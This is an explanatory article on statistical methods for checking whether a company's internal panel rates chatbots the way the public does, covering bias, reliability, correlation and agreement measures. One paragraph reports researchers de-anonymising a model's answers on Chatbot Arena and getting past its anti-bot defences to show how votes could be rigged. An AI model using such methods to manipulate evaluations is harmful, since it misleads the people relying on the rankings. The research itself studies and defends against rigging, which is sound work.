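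The gap in expected usefulness was 0.25 points before use and smaller afterwards. The Alexa gap was about 0.6 stars, if we take the public's average as 3.0. The two scales measure different things, but expectations of this strength would probably explain less than half of the Alexa gap. The simplest precaution is to hide the model's name from both groups, as Amazon hid the names of the teams. Where employees would recognise their own product anyway, Morabito and colleagues suggest measuring people's expectations beforehand and allowing for them in the analysis.

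### Experience with chatbots

Employees of a chatbot company have probably used more chatbots than the average customer. That experience might make them stricter, as it may have done for the frequent Alexa users, or change what they like. Among Srinivas and colleagues' participants, seven of the 24 people with moderate or extensive experience of chatbots liked the most directive coach best, which gave advice straight away, compared with none of the seven people with little experience. Experienced users may have preferred the style they were used to. But with so few people, a split this uneven would arise by chance about 13% of the time.

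Morabito and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were no less affected by false descriptions than other people, so experienced employees still need a blind test. A study should also record how much each participant uses chatbots, so analysts can compare experienced employees with experienced customers.

Raters also gain experience during a study, and their standards may rise over time, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues. Both groups should therefore rate the same fixed versions of the chatbots in the same weeks.

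### Who leaves a rating

Most users never rate a conversation. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, say that usually less than a few percent of conversations get feedback, and argue that this feedback comes mainly from people who were delighted or, far more often, disappointed.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 conversations satisfy the user, and 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users click a rating button. The company receives eight thumbs up and ten thumbs down, so its approval rate appears to be 44% instead of 80%. Panel members who have to rate every conversation will then look far more generous than the public, even if their opinions are the same.

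Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, cite a real chatbot whose approval rate was 34% in the raw feedback and 83% after correction. The 83% is an estimate from the kind of correction they advocate, not an independent measurement. They also simulated biased feedback on a public dataset, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth. Their best method was off by 4 to 13 percentage points, but only when they supplied rough figures for how often thumbs up arrived and how heavily thumbs down outnumbered them. Without that information, similar methods were off by 22 to 33 points. Collecting representative ratings is therefore much safer than trying to correct biased ones afterward.

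User ratings are not always mostly negative. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, reports that about three-quarters of users' ratings were positive in October and November 2024. It also notes that the users who gave ratings were a self-selected group. If dissatisfied users were more likely to give ratings there too, the true share of satisfied users must have been even higher, but the raw figure alone doesn't show whether they were.

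To compare customers' ratings with a panel's, the company should pick customer conversations at random, ask for a rating at the end of each, and record how many customers decline. Panel members should be free to stop a conversation early, as customers are, because otherwise they will rate conversations that a bored customer would have abandoned.

### Careless and hostile votes

Even a large public sample can be wrong because some people vote carelessly or cheat. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, examined how bad votes could affect Chatbot Arena's rankings. They took 55,000 real votes on 64 models, treated the votes as honest, and replaced some with bad ones.

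When Zhao and colleagues made 10% of the votes random, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed 21st. When they instead gave 10% of the votes to a cheat who always favoured one model, that model rose each time. Mistral-7b-instruct, for example, went from 36th to 29th. The three models together appear in fewer than a tenth of the comparisons, so their positions were easier to disturb than most. Zhao and colleagues also stress that nobody knows what share of real votes is careless.

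Hiding the models' names does not prevent cheating. A developer with access to a model's internal probabilities can check whether an answer is likely to have come from it. Zhao and colleagues' method identified at least 91% of a model's own answers and rejected at least 86% of other models' answers. The researchers also got past the site's defences against automated voting, though they cast only tie votes to avoid distorting the data.

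Careless ratings have a more predictable effect on averages, pulling them toward the middle of the scale. If 10% of people pick a star rating at random, their average is 3. A chatbot that deserves 4.0 then gets 3.9, and one that deserves 2.0 gets 2.1. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks by a tenth. A careful panel would then seem to exaggerate the differences between chatbots, when in fact the public's ratings understated them. If Finch and colleagues' students and crowd workers were less careful than the developers, this could be another reason the developers' gaps were larger.

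Honest people can disagree with everyone else, so disagreement alone is a poor reason to remove someone. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science undergraduates to compare answers to open-ended questions, with clear instructions and unlimited time. Their agreement never rose above 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A better check is whether someone's overall ranking of the chatbots resembles other people's, or whether they can spot an obviously bad conversation planted among the real ones. Panel members should take the same tests, or the company will be comparing an unscreened panel with a screened public.

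### Groups within the public

Groups within the public also have different preferences. In the HUMAINE study, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

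Some of this movement is noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But the groups were of similar size, so noise does not explain why age mattered about twice as much as politics or ethnicity. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which recruits research participants and sells the kind of carefully balanced sample their paper recommends. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also found that groups of voters on LMArena, a later name for Chatbot Arena, differed substantially in which of two models they preferred.

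Such differences can create a gap between a panel and the public that has nothing to do with expertise or employment. Suppose people under 35 give a chatbot 4.0 on average and older people give it 3.0. If 80% of the panel but only 40% of the public is under 35, the panel's average will be 3.8 and the public's will be 3.4. The panel would appear 0.4 points more generous, even though its members rated the chatbot the same as members of the public their age. An analyst can correct this by averaging the panel's ratings within each age group and then weighting the groups by their share of the chatbot's users. This works only if the panel includes enough older people to give a reliable average.

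### A crossed design

A company can separate most of these causes by asking the panel and the public the same two questions. Half the people in each group, chosen at random, rate how they feel about speaking with the chatbot again, and the other half rate how coherent and engaging it was. Each person should answer only one question, because the halo effect might lead someone who answered both to repeat the same score. The software assigns chatbots at random, hides their names and keeps their versions fixed.

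Suppose the averages come out like this:

| | Speaking with it again | Coherent and engaging |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Panel | 3.1 | 2.8 |

A study that copied Amazon's design would have only the public's 3.5 and the panel's 2.8, a gap of 0.7 points, or 20%. The full table splits that gap into two parts: changing the question lowers the score by 0.3 in either group, and switching from the public to the panel lowers it by 0.4 on either question. If the panel's score for coherence had instead been 2.5, changing the question would have lowered the panel's score by 0.6 but the public's by only 0.3. The effect of the question would then depend on the group, and the company would need a separate correction for each question.

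The 0.4 could still come from the panel's conversations, since employees may set a chatbot harder tests than customers do. So the company should also take a random sample of conversations from each group and have other members of both groups read and rate them, using the same question as the original rater. (It would need the users' permission to share their conversations.) Each comparison then has its own use:

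| Comparison | What stays the same | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Panel and public rating their own conversations | Question, chatbots, dates | The whole effect of the group, including how its members talk to the chatbot |
| The two questions within one group | Group, chatbots, dates | The wording |
| Panel readers and public readers of the same conversations | Conversations, question | The groups' standards of judgment |
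| Public users and public readers of the same conversations | Conversations, question, group | Having held the conversation |
| Public readers' ratings of the panel's and the public's conversations | Readers, question, chatbots | Whether the panel has worse conversations |

People cannot be randomly assigned to be customers or employees, so a difference between the groups may reflect expertise, employment, age or experience. To separate expertise from employment, the company can divide its panel into chatbot specialists and other staff, such as accountants, and recruit some specialists from outside. It can then estimate the effect of employment by comparing inside with outside specialists, or accountants with customers, and the effect of expertise by comparing specialists with accountants. The outside specialists will be the hardest to recruit, as Finch and colleagues found, and they should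 not work for a competitor.

The number of people in each group matters more than the number of ratings. If raters' personal strictness has a standard deviation of σ_r and the remaining variation in single ratings has a standard deviation of σ_e, the standard error of a group's average is

√(σ_r² / number of raters + σ_e² / number of ratings).

If σ_r is 0.6 points and σ_e is 1.2, three people who give 177 ratings between them, as the developers did, produce a standard error of 0.36, almost as large as the 0.4-point effect in the example. Ten people giving 300 ratings between them reduce it to 0.20, and 100 people giving three each reduce it to 0.09. Each person should rate at least two of the chatbots, so that an analyst can tell a strict rater from a bad chatbot.

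## Measuring whether the two groups rank chatbots alike

Once the panel and the public have rated the same chatbots under the same conditions, an analyst can check whether they put them in the same order. The calculation has five steps:

1. Average each group's ratings of each chatbot.
2. Rank the chatbots by the public's averages, and again by the panel's.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of averages or ranks.
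4. Put a confidence interval on the correlation, because there are usually few chatbots.
5. Compare the correlation with the *noise ceiling*, the highest value the two groups could be expected to reach given the random error in their averages.

If people chose between pairs of answers instead of giving scores, Bradley–Terry strengths replace the averages. Amazon published only the result of the third step, 0.93, but the last two steps greatly affect how to interpret that number.

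### Three correlation coefficients

Pearson's *r* uses the averages themselves. If *xᵢ* is the public's average for chatbot *i*, *yᵢ* is the panel's, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the means across all the chatbots, then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²].

It equals 1 when the chatbots fall on a rising straight line in a plot of one group's averages against the other's.

Spearman's *ρ* (rho) is Pearson's *r* calculated on the ranks. When no chatbots tie, it simplifies to

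ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)],

where *dᵢ* is the difference between chatbot *i*'s two ranks and *n* is the number of chatbots.

Kendall's *τ* (tau) looks at every possible pair of chatbots. If both groups prefer the same member of a pair, the pair is concordant, and if they prefer different ones it is discordant. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs,

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2].

To see how the three differ, take Ash, Birch and Cedar from the earlier example and add two more invented chatbots.

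| Chatbot | Public's mean | Panel's mean | Public's rank | Panel's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Birch | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Cedar | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3 | 4 |
| Elm | 2.9 | 2.6 | 4 | 3 |
| Fir | 1.6 | 1.0 | 5 | 5 |

The groups disagree only about the order of Cedar and Elm. On the same data, Pearson's *r* is 0.98, Spearman's *ρ* is 0.90 and Kendall's *τ* is 0.80. A *τ* of 0.80 therefore doesn't indicate weaker agreement than a *ρ* of 0.90, and readers can't tell how much agreement a study found if it doesn't name its coefficient.

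Pearson's *r* suits a company that cares about the size of the gaps between chatbots, for example to predict the public's scores from the panel's, but one very bad chatbot can dominate the result. Spearman's *ρ* suits questions about order alone. Because it squares the differences in rank, it is sensitive to a chatbot that the two groups rank very differently. Kendall's *τ* is the easiest to explain to a manager, because (1 − τ)/2 is the share of pairs that the groups order differently. In the example that share is 10%, so if the company picked two of the five chatbots at random, there would be a 90% chance that the panel and the public preferred the same one.

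All three statistics stay the same if the panel marks every chatbot down by the same number of points or the same percentage, so they don't measure rating bias.

### What 0.93 means with 15 chatbots

If Amazon's 0.93 is Spearman's *ρ*, we can use the formula to work out how far apart the two groups' rankings were. With 15 chatbots, *n*(*n*² − 1) is 3,360, so the squared rank differences add up to 0.07 × 3,360 / 6, or about 39. Dividing by 15 and taking the square root gives a typical difference of 1.6 places between a chatbot's two ranks.

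The sum must be even when there are no ties, so it was probably 38 or 40. It would be 38, for example, if the panel swapped the public's 1st and 4th chatbots, its 5th and 7th, its 8th and 10th, its 11th and 12th, and its 13th and 14th, and left the other five where they were. The correlation would still be 0.93, even though ten of the 15 chatbots had moved and the public's favourite had dropped to fourth.

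Those swaps reverse 13 of the 105 possible pairs, or 12%. A more general calculation gives almost the same answer. If both groups' averages follow a normal distribution, Kendall's *τ* equals (2/π) arcsin *r*, a formula that Bonett and Wright (2000) use in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*. An *r* of 0.93 then gives a *τ* of 0.76, which means the two groups disagree about 12% of pairs. The disagreements are mostly about chatbots with similar scores, so the risk that the groups disagree is much lower than 12% when a company is choosing between a good chatbot and a poor one, and higher when the two are close.

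The 0.93 is also only an estimate. With a different set of 15 chatbots, the same two groups would have produced a somewhat different figure. The usual way to calculate an interval is the statistician Ronald Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale near 1 so that the errors become roughly symmetrical:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)].

The standard error of *z* is 1/√(*n* − 3). For a correlation of 0.93, *z* is 1.66, and with 15 chatbots the standard error is 0.29. The 95% interval for *z* extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 1.09 to 2.22, which converts back to correlations of 0.80 to 0.98. The groups would disagree about roughly 20% of pairs at the low end of that interval and 7% at the high end.

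Bonett and Wright show that the standard error for Spearman's *ρ*, which is calculated from ranks, is closer to √[(1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3)]. This correction widens the interval to between 0.75 and 0.98. In their simulations with 20 pairs of values and a true correlation of 0.9, the corrected 95% interval contained the true value 95.1% of the time, compared with 92.4% for an older formula.

Statisticians disagree about how large a sample Fisher's method needs. Bonett and Wright repeat a 1938 recommendation to use it for Pearson's *r* only with 25 or more pairs, while *Comparing Seventeen Interval Estimates for a Bivariate Normal Correlation Coefficient* (2014) found it close to its stated accuracy at every sample size tested. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) recommends it for rank correlations too, because it improves on simpler intervals when samples are small and correlations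 are strong. For 15 chatbots, the interval is probably good enough if its limits aren't treated as accurate to two decimal places.

Holding more conversations would not narrow this interval much, because its width comes mainly from the small number of chatbots. According to Bonett and Wright's tables, a study would need 86 chatbots to get an interval 0.1 wide around a Spearman correlation of 0.90, and 27 to get one 0.2 wide. A company could reach 27 by including old versions of its chatbot, but versions that share most of their faults add less information than unrelated chatbots.

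If a company cares only about the chatbots it tested, it can estimate the uncertainty in the correlation by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples of raters from its data, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the correlation each time. The resulting confidence interval shrinks as the number of raters grows.

### Why four chatbots are too few

Svikhnushina and Pu found a correlation of 0.97 between users' and readers' average scores, but they compared only four chatbots. With *n* = 4, the standard error of Fisher's *z* is 1, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.13, which is hardly any agreement, to almost exactly 1.

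Counting the possible orders leads to the same conclusion. Four chatbots can be ranked in 24 ways, so a panel that ranked them at random would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the public's order. Three other orders differ from the public's by a single swap of neighbours, which gives a *ρ* of 0.8. A random ranking therefore has a 1 in 6 chance of reaching a *ρ* of 0.8 or higher.

With only three systems, a random ranking matches the human ranking exactly one time in six. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compared human ratings of three translation systems with automatic scores and found Spearman correlations of 1.0 for Fongbe and 0.5 for Hausa on two common measures. The difference comes from one swap in the Hausa ranking, where the automatic scores put Claude first and people preferred GPT-4o. Fisher's formula cannot give a confidence interval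 here because *n* − 3 is zero.

Even a dozen or so systems can be too few to show whether two groups rank chatbots alike. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) collected published rank correlations for AI agents to see whether rankings on public tests hold up on hidden ones. One correlation, −0.13 among 13 systems, had an interval from −0.64 to 0.45, which is consistent with either a strong negative relationship or a moderate positive one. Another, 0.69 among 20 systems, had an interval from 0.35 to 0.87.

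### The noise ceiling

Two groups with identical tastes would not produce identical rankings, because each chatbot's average rating depends partly on chance. For example, one chatbot may happen to be rated by several users in a bad mood. The noise ceiling measures how much this chance variation limits the correlation between the two groups.

Suppose the true average ratings of the chatbots, the ones an endless supply of conversations would reveal, have a standard deviation of σ_b. Ratings of the same chatbot vary around its true average with a standard deviation of σ_w. After *m* conversations per chatbot, the averages have a variance of σ_b² from real differences and σ_w²/*m* from luck. The *reliability* of the averages is the share that comes from real differences:

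R = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²/m).

Luck in the public's ratings has nothing to do with luck in the panel's, so it adds to the spread of each group's averages without adding to what they have in common. It follows that

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(R_public × R_panel).

If the two groups have identical tastes, the true correlation is 1 and the observed correlation should be around √(R_public × R_panel), which is the noise ceiling. Because the ceiling is an expected value, the observed correlation can exceed it by chance in a small sample. The formula applies to Pearson's *r*, and the ceiling for Spearman's *ρ* is usually slightly lower.

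The table below uses the Alexa ratings' standard deviation of 1.5 stars for σ_w. That figure includes differences between chatbots, but removing them would barely change it. Venkatesh and colleagues did not publish the spread between chatbots, so the second and third columns assume 0.3 stars and the last column assumes 0.1.

| Conversations per chatbot | Reliability (spread 0.3) | Ceiling against an error-free average (spread 0.3) | Reliability (spread 0.1) |
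|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

When both groups hold the same number of conversations, the ceiling equals the reliability. If each group held 100 conversations per chatbot, the expected correlation would therefore be at most 0.80, even if the groups had the same tastes. A correlation of 0.80 would not show that the panel's tastes differ from the public's.

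The public gave so many ratings in the Alexa Prize that chance barely affected its averages. With one conversation per employee, or about 67 per chatbot, the ceiling would have been 0.85, which is lower than the reported 0.93. Either the employees held more conversations (about 160 per chatbot would raise the ceiling to 0.93), or the chatbots differed by more than 0.3 stars, or the result was lucky. In the first two cases, the employees may have agreed with the public about as closely as their sample allowed.

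The engagement evaluators' sample is better documented. Their 10,000 conversations come to about 667 per chatbot, which gives a reliability of 0.96 and a ceiling of 0.98 on the correlation. Dividing their observed correlation of 0.93 by 0.98 gives an estimated true correlation of 0.95. Under these assumptions, luck explains only a little of the disagreement, but with 15 chatbots the interval around the estimate is wide.

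A company with its own data can estimate a group's reliability without assuming a spread. It can randomly divide the group's raters into two halves, calculate each chatbot's average rating in each half, and correlate the two sets of averages. If the correlation is *h*, the reliability of the whole group is 2*h*/(1 + *h*), by the Spearman–Brown formula. A correlation of 0.80 implies a reliability of 0.89. The company should split the group by person, not by conversation, so that one strict rater's scores do not end up in both halves, and average the results of many random splits.

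*Ideation Arena* (2026) reports a similar check on a panel of 105 researchers, who cast more than 6,000 votes on research ideas generated by language models. Rankings recalculated from a random half of the panel had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full panel's ranking over 200 draws. This overstates the panel's reliability a little, because the half-panel's votes also counted towards the full ranking. If the random errors in the two halves are independent, a correlation of 0.98 between a half and the whole implies a correlation of about 0.92 between the two halves. The whole panel's reliability would then be about 0.96, which is still very high for a subject on which experts often disagree.

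A correlation with public ratings can be meaningless when those ratings are mostly noise. *SlopBench* (2026), a test of repetitive AI writing, compared an automatic score with the public's votes on 18 models and found a correlation of −0.12. A strong negative correlation would have supported the score. The paper then simulated the voting as if all 18 models were equally repetitive, and chance alone reproduced most of the spread in their public ratings. The votes could barely separate the models, so no score could have correlated strongly with them. Any company can run this kind of simulation before blaming its panel for a poor match.

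The reliability has to be that of the averages for whole chatbots. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, gives an example of what goes wrong otherwise, using SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries that 16 programs wrote of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary, and both groups were consistent in rating single summaries. For coherence, the reliability of the average ratings was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd workers, which puts the ceiling on the correlation between the groups at 0.81, but the actual correlation was 0.04.

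The crowd workers agreed on which articles' summaries to rate highly, but not on which programs wrote the best summaries. The article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in their ratings, while the program accounted for about 1%, no more than chance would produce. Ranking the 16 programs by the crowd workers' average ratings would therefore have given an order close to random. Chatbot raters could also agree with one another without ranking the chatbots reliably, if they all enjoyed talking about films more than tax and hardly noticed which chatbot they were talking to.

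Narayanan could not identify the cause. The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second, so the groups differed in procedure as well as expertise. The same paper cites a 2021 machine translation study in which Freitag and colleagues found that professional translators and crowd workers ranked systems substantially differently. Neither case involves chatbots, but together they are a good reason not to assume that a correlation of 0.93 is typical.

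### When the chatbots are close in quality

A correlation depends on which chatbots are compared as well as on the two groups of people. If Fir, the worst chatbot in the invented example, is dropped, Spearman's *ρ* falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and Kendall's *τ* from 0.80 to 0.67, even though no one's ratings have changed. Statisticians call this *restriction of range*.

Part of the fall is due to chance. When the spread between chatbots shrinks from 0.3 stars to 0.1, the reliability of 100 conversations drops from 0.80 to 0.31, as the table shows. Using more conversations can raise it again.

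They cannot repair the part that comes from taste. Suppose that, after allowing for the panel's general harshness, its true average for a chatbot differs from the public's by an amount that varies from chatbot to chatbot, with a standard deviation of 0.12 stars. If the public's averages have a spread of σ_b, the true correlation is

σ_b / √(σ_b² + 0.12²).

The correlation between the panel's and the public's ratings is 0.93 when the spread among chatbots is 0.3 stars, but only 0.64 when the spread is 0.1. The panel predicts the public's opinion of a given chatbot equally well in both cases, but with the smaller spread, its errors are larger than the differences between chatbots.

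Research on automatic scores shows the same pattern. A review, *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), describes earlier work in which the scores correlated less closely with human judgments among the best systems and among systems of similar quality. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) cites a related finding that Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses, are least reliable for models of similar strength.

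Users seem to be similarly satisfied with today's leading assistants. For *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Awan, Munaf and Noor surveyed people who used AI assistants in late 2025 and received 388 responses. Participants rated their overall satisfaction with each assistant they had used, from 1 to 5.

| Assistant | Ratings | Mean satisfaction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 45 | 3.80 | 3.50–4.10 |
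| ChatGPT | 139 | 3.78 | 3.60–3.97 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 3.78 | 3.51–4.04 |
| Gemini | 88 | 3.51 | 3.31–3.71 |
| Grok | 26 | 3.50 | 3.14–3.86 |
| Mistral | 19 | 3.32 | 2.72–3.92 |
| Llama | 21 | 2.95 | 2.39–3.52 |

The mean ratings of the top three assistants are within 0.02 points of one another. If that were the true gap, and ratings had a standard deviation of 1, a study would need nearly 40,000 ratings of each assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Across all seven assistants, the means have a standard deviation of 0.31, about the spread assumed for the Alexa chatbots. Without Llama this falls to 0.20, and some of the remaining spread is due to chance. A panel could therefore do well at ranking all seven but order the top three no better than chance.

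The survey is a limited measure of the chatbots themselves. Awan and colleagues recruited mostly through technology forums and professional networks, and 80% of the participants used AI assistants daily. Participants knew which product they were rating and judged the whole service, including its price and design. They had also chosen what to use, and people usually stop using an assistant they dislike, which pushes the average ratings closer together. Blind ratings of the same conversations might show larger differences.

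A company can raise its panel's correlation with the public by adding a few old or deliberately weak chatbots to the test. This is useful for checking that the panel is paying attention, but misleading if the company uses the higher correlation to justify trusting the panel to choose between two good chatbots. The company should calculate the correlation on chatbots about as similar as the ones it has to choose between. Reporting the panel's errors in stars, like the 0.12 above, also helps, because a narrower range of chatbots does not automatically make those errors larger.

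### VisionArena's experts and the public

*VisionArena*, the study of chatbots that work with images, has the closest recent equivalent to the Alexa comparison. Its public ranking is based on 30,000 comparisons, called battles, between 17 models. To check the public's votes, the researchers sampled five English-language battles for each pair of models and asked their four PhD students to vote on them, which produced 516 labelled battles. They then compared the Bradley–Terry scores calculated from the students' votes with those calculated from the public's.

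Pearson's *r* was 0.88 and Spearman's *ρ* was 0.87. If the comparison included all 17 models, the interval is 0.69 to 0.96 for Pearson and, with the correction for ranks, 0.62 to 0.96 for Spearman. Both intervals overlap heavily with the one around Amazon's 0.93, so there is no good evidence that the PhD students matched the public less closely than Amazon's employees did. The number of models is a little uncertain, because five battles for every pair of 17 models would have come to 680.

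The students' sample was small enough for the noise ceiling to matter. Each model took part in about 61 of the 516 battles. Even if every battle were evenly matched, which would make the votes most informative, 61 battles would leave a standard error of about 0.26 in a model's strength. Assuming the true strengths had a standard deviation of 0.5, the ceiling would be about 0.89, so the observed 0.88 would be nearly as high as possible.

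Language may also have lowered the correlation. The public's battles were in 90 languages, while the students' were only in English. *VisionArena* reports that Google's Gemini models did worse in languages other than English. Comparing the students with only the English-speaking public would have been fairer.

Three of the experts labelled the same 100 battles, so their votes can be compared battle by battle. Excluding ties, experts agreed with the user 72% of the time and with one another 77% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 56% and 59%. Experts therefore agreed with users almost as often as with one another, and with only 100 battles, the gap of three to five points could easily be chance.

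### Agreement at the top of the ranking

A company usually wants to release the best chatbot and cares little whether its panel can tell the 11th from the 12th. The ordinary coefficients, however, treat errors at the top and bottom of the ranking alike. With 15 chatbots, swapping either the top two or the bottom two lowers Spearman's *ρ* from 1 to 0.996 and Kendall's *τ* from 1 to 0.98.

In the example with a *ρ* of 0.93, the panel placed the public's favourite chatbot fourth. If the same pattern of swaps were turned upside down, a second panel would place the public's favourite first and the chatbot the public rated lowest 12th. The correlation would be the same, but only the second panel would have picked the public's favourite.

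The top of a ranking is often fragile too. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) looked for the fewest votes they could remove to change which model came first.

| Votes | Total | Removed to change first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, public | 57,477 | 5 (0.01%) |
| VisionArena, public | 29,849 | 50 (0.17%) |
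| MT-Bench, mostly expert | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) |

These are worst cases, because Oyarhoseini and colleagues chose the votes that would disrupt the ranking most. When they changed votes at random, the overall order hardly moved. The results show that a whole ranking can be stable while first place depends on a few votes. If the public's winner is that uncertain, a panel that picks the runner-up has not clearly made a mistake. The results don't show that experts produce steadier rankings than the public, because the three collections cover different models and the number of votes needed to change the winner depends mostly on how far ahead the leader was.

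Venkatesh and colleagues handled near-ties with what they called a "winners circle". On each measurement, a chatbot scored 1 if it came within the 95% error bar of the two chatbots that the public rated highest, and 0 otherwise. In their sample table of seven chatbots, four were in the circle by the public's ratings but only two by the engagement evaluators'. Comparing these groups is fairer than comparing exact ranks, but small samples have wide error bars, which can put almost every chatbot in the circle.

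A simpler measure is the overlap between the two groups' top *k* chatbots. If two of the panel's top three are also in the public's top three, the overlap is 67%. This should be compared with the overlap expected by chance, which is 20% when three chatbots are picked at random from 15 and 75% when they are picked from four.

For a company choosing one chatbot, the most useful number is how much satisfaction the public would lose if the panel chose. This loss is the public's average rating of its own favourite minus its average rating of the panel's favourite. By Awan and colleagues' figures, a panel that chose ChatGPT over Claude, the public's favourite, would lower users' satisfaction by only 0.02 points, too little to matter to them, while one that chose Llama would lower it by 0.85. Fresh public ratings would give a better estimate of the loss, because the chatbot that came first in the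 original sample probably scored higher partly by luck, which makes the loss look bigger than it is.

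## Measuring agreement on single conversations and answers

Engineers need more than a ranking of chatbots to find the conversations that went badly. A company might ask its panel to read a sample of conversations and mark the ones that left users unhappy, but this only works if panel members and users tend to rate the same conversation alike. Often they don't, even when the two groups rank whole chatbots in nearly the same order.

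### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

A small study by Finch and Choi illustrates the usual measures of agreement. They took 100 conversations that their university's chatbot had with Alexa users in the 2020 contest, 20 for each user rating from 1 to 5. Their expert read the conversations and rated them on the same scale. They also compared the ratings after grouping them into low (1 or 2) and high (3 to 5). They did not publish the table below, but its counts are the only whole numbers that fit the totals and the kappa they reported.

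| | User: low | User: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: low | 28 | 28 | 56 |
| Expert: high | 12 | 32 | 44 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

*Percentage agreement* is the share of conversations that the expert and the users put in the same category, here 28 + 32 = 60%. It overstates how well they agree, because people who rate at random also agree some of the time. If the expert's ratings had nothing to do with the users', both would still have rated 22.4% of conversations "low" (0.56 × 0.40) and 26.4% "high" (0.44 × 0.60), so they would have agreed on 48.8%.

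*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_c* the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c) = (0.600 − 0.488) / (1 − 0.488) = 0.22.

Agreement between the expert and the users was therefore about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect. On the full five-point scale, kappa was only 0.13. Each of the five user ratings made up a fifth of the sample, so chance agreement was 20%, and a kappa of 0.13 means that the expert and the user gave the same rating about 30% of the time.

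Ordinary kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as disagreeing just as much as ratings of 1 and 5. *Weighted kappa* gives partial credit for ratings that are close, for example by counting a one-point difference on a five-point scale as a quarter of a full disagreement. The two versions can give quite different results on the same ratings, so readers need to know which one a study used.

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

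α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where *D_o* is the observed disagreement and *D_e* the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled. In the example, *D_o* is 0.40. The expert and the users gave 200 ratings between them, 96 low and 104 high, so two ratings drawn at random differ with a probability of 2 × 96 × 104 / (200 × 199) = 0.502. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.502 = 0.20. It is useful when many people each rate some of the conversations, because, as *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) sets out, it works with any number of raters, with missing ratings and with different kinds of scale.

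Alpha is slightly lower than kappa here because it pools everyone's ratings, so the expert's harshness counts as disagreement. Kappa allows for the expert saying "low" more often. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, therefore prefer a form of kappa for comparing two groups, since the groups may well use the scale differently.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when almost every rating is the same. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and some want to abandon kappa because of it. Suppose users are satisfied with 95% of conversations, a panel also marks 95% as satisfying, and the two agree on 92%. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is only 0.16. A company looking for unhappy users should still take the low kappa seriously, because only one in five of the conversations that the panel marks as unsatisfying had an unhappy user.

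### Agreement within each group

A kappa of 0.22 between an expert and users does not show that experts have different tastes, because two users might agree no better with each other. A common rule of thumb is that kappa should be at least 0.6, but Wong and colleagues think this is unreasonable for matters of opinion. They report that agreement between people rating satisfaction or preference is typically 0.3 to 0.5.

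They propose comparing the agreement between two groups with the agreement inside each. Their *cross-kappa* works like kappa, except that every pair of ratings consists of one from each group. It is approximately

κ_x ≈ ρ × √(A_panel × A_public),

where the two *A*s are the agreement within each group and *ρ* is how closely the groups' average ratings of each conversation would correlate if very many people rated each one. This is the noise ceiling again, applied to single conversations. If panel members agree with one another at 0.5 and the public at 0.3, agreement between the groups can be expected to reach only 0.39, even if their tastes are identical.

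In the ratings that Finch and colleagues collected in 2023, agreement was 0.46 among the outside students and 0.29 among the crowd workers, which puts the ceiling on agreement between the two groups at 0.37. Their actual agreement was somewhere from 0.23 to 0.28, or 63% to 77% of that ceiling.

In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) divide the agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that members agree with one another as much as they agree with outsiders, and a higher ratio means that they agree more with one another. To test whether a ratio could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffle people's group labels, recalculate the ratio, and count how often it is larger than the real one. They used the method on 350 chatbot conversations that 104 people had rated for safety, with groups defined by age, gender and race. A company could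 use the same method with its panel and the public as the groups.

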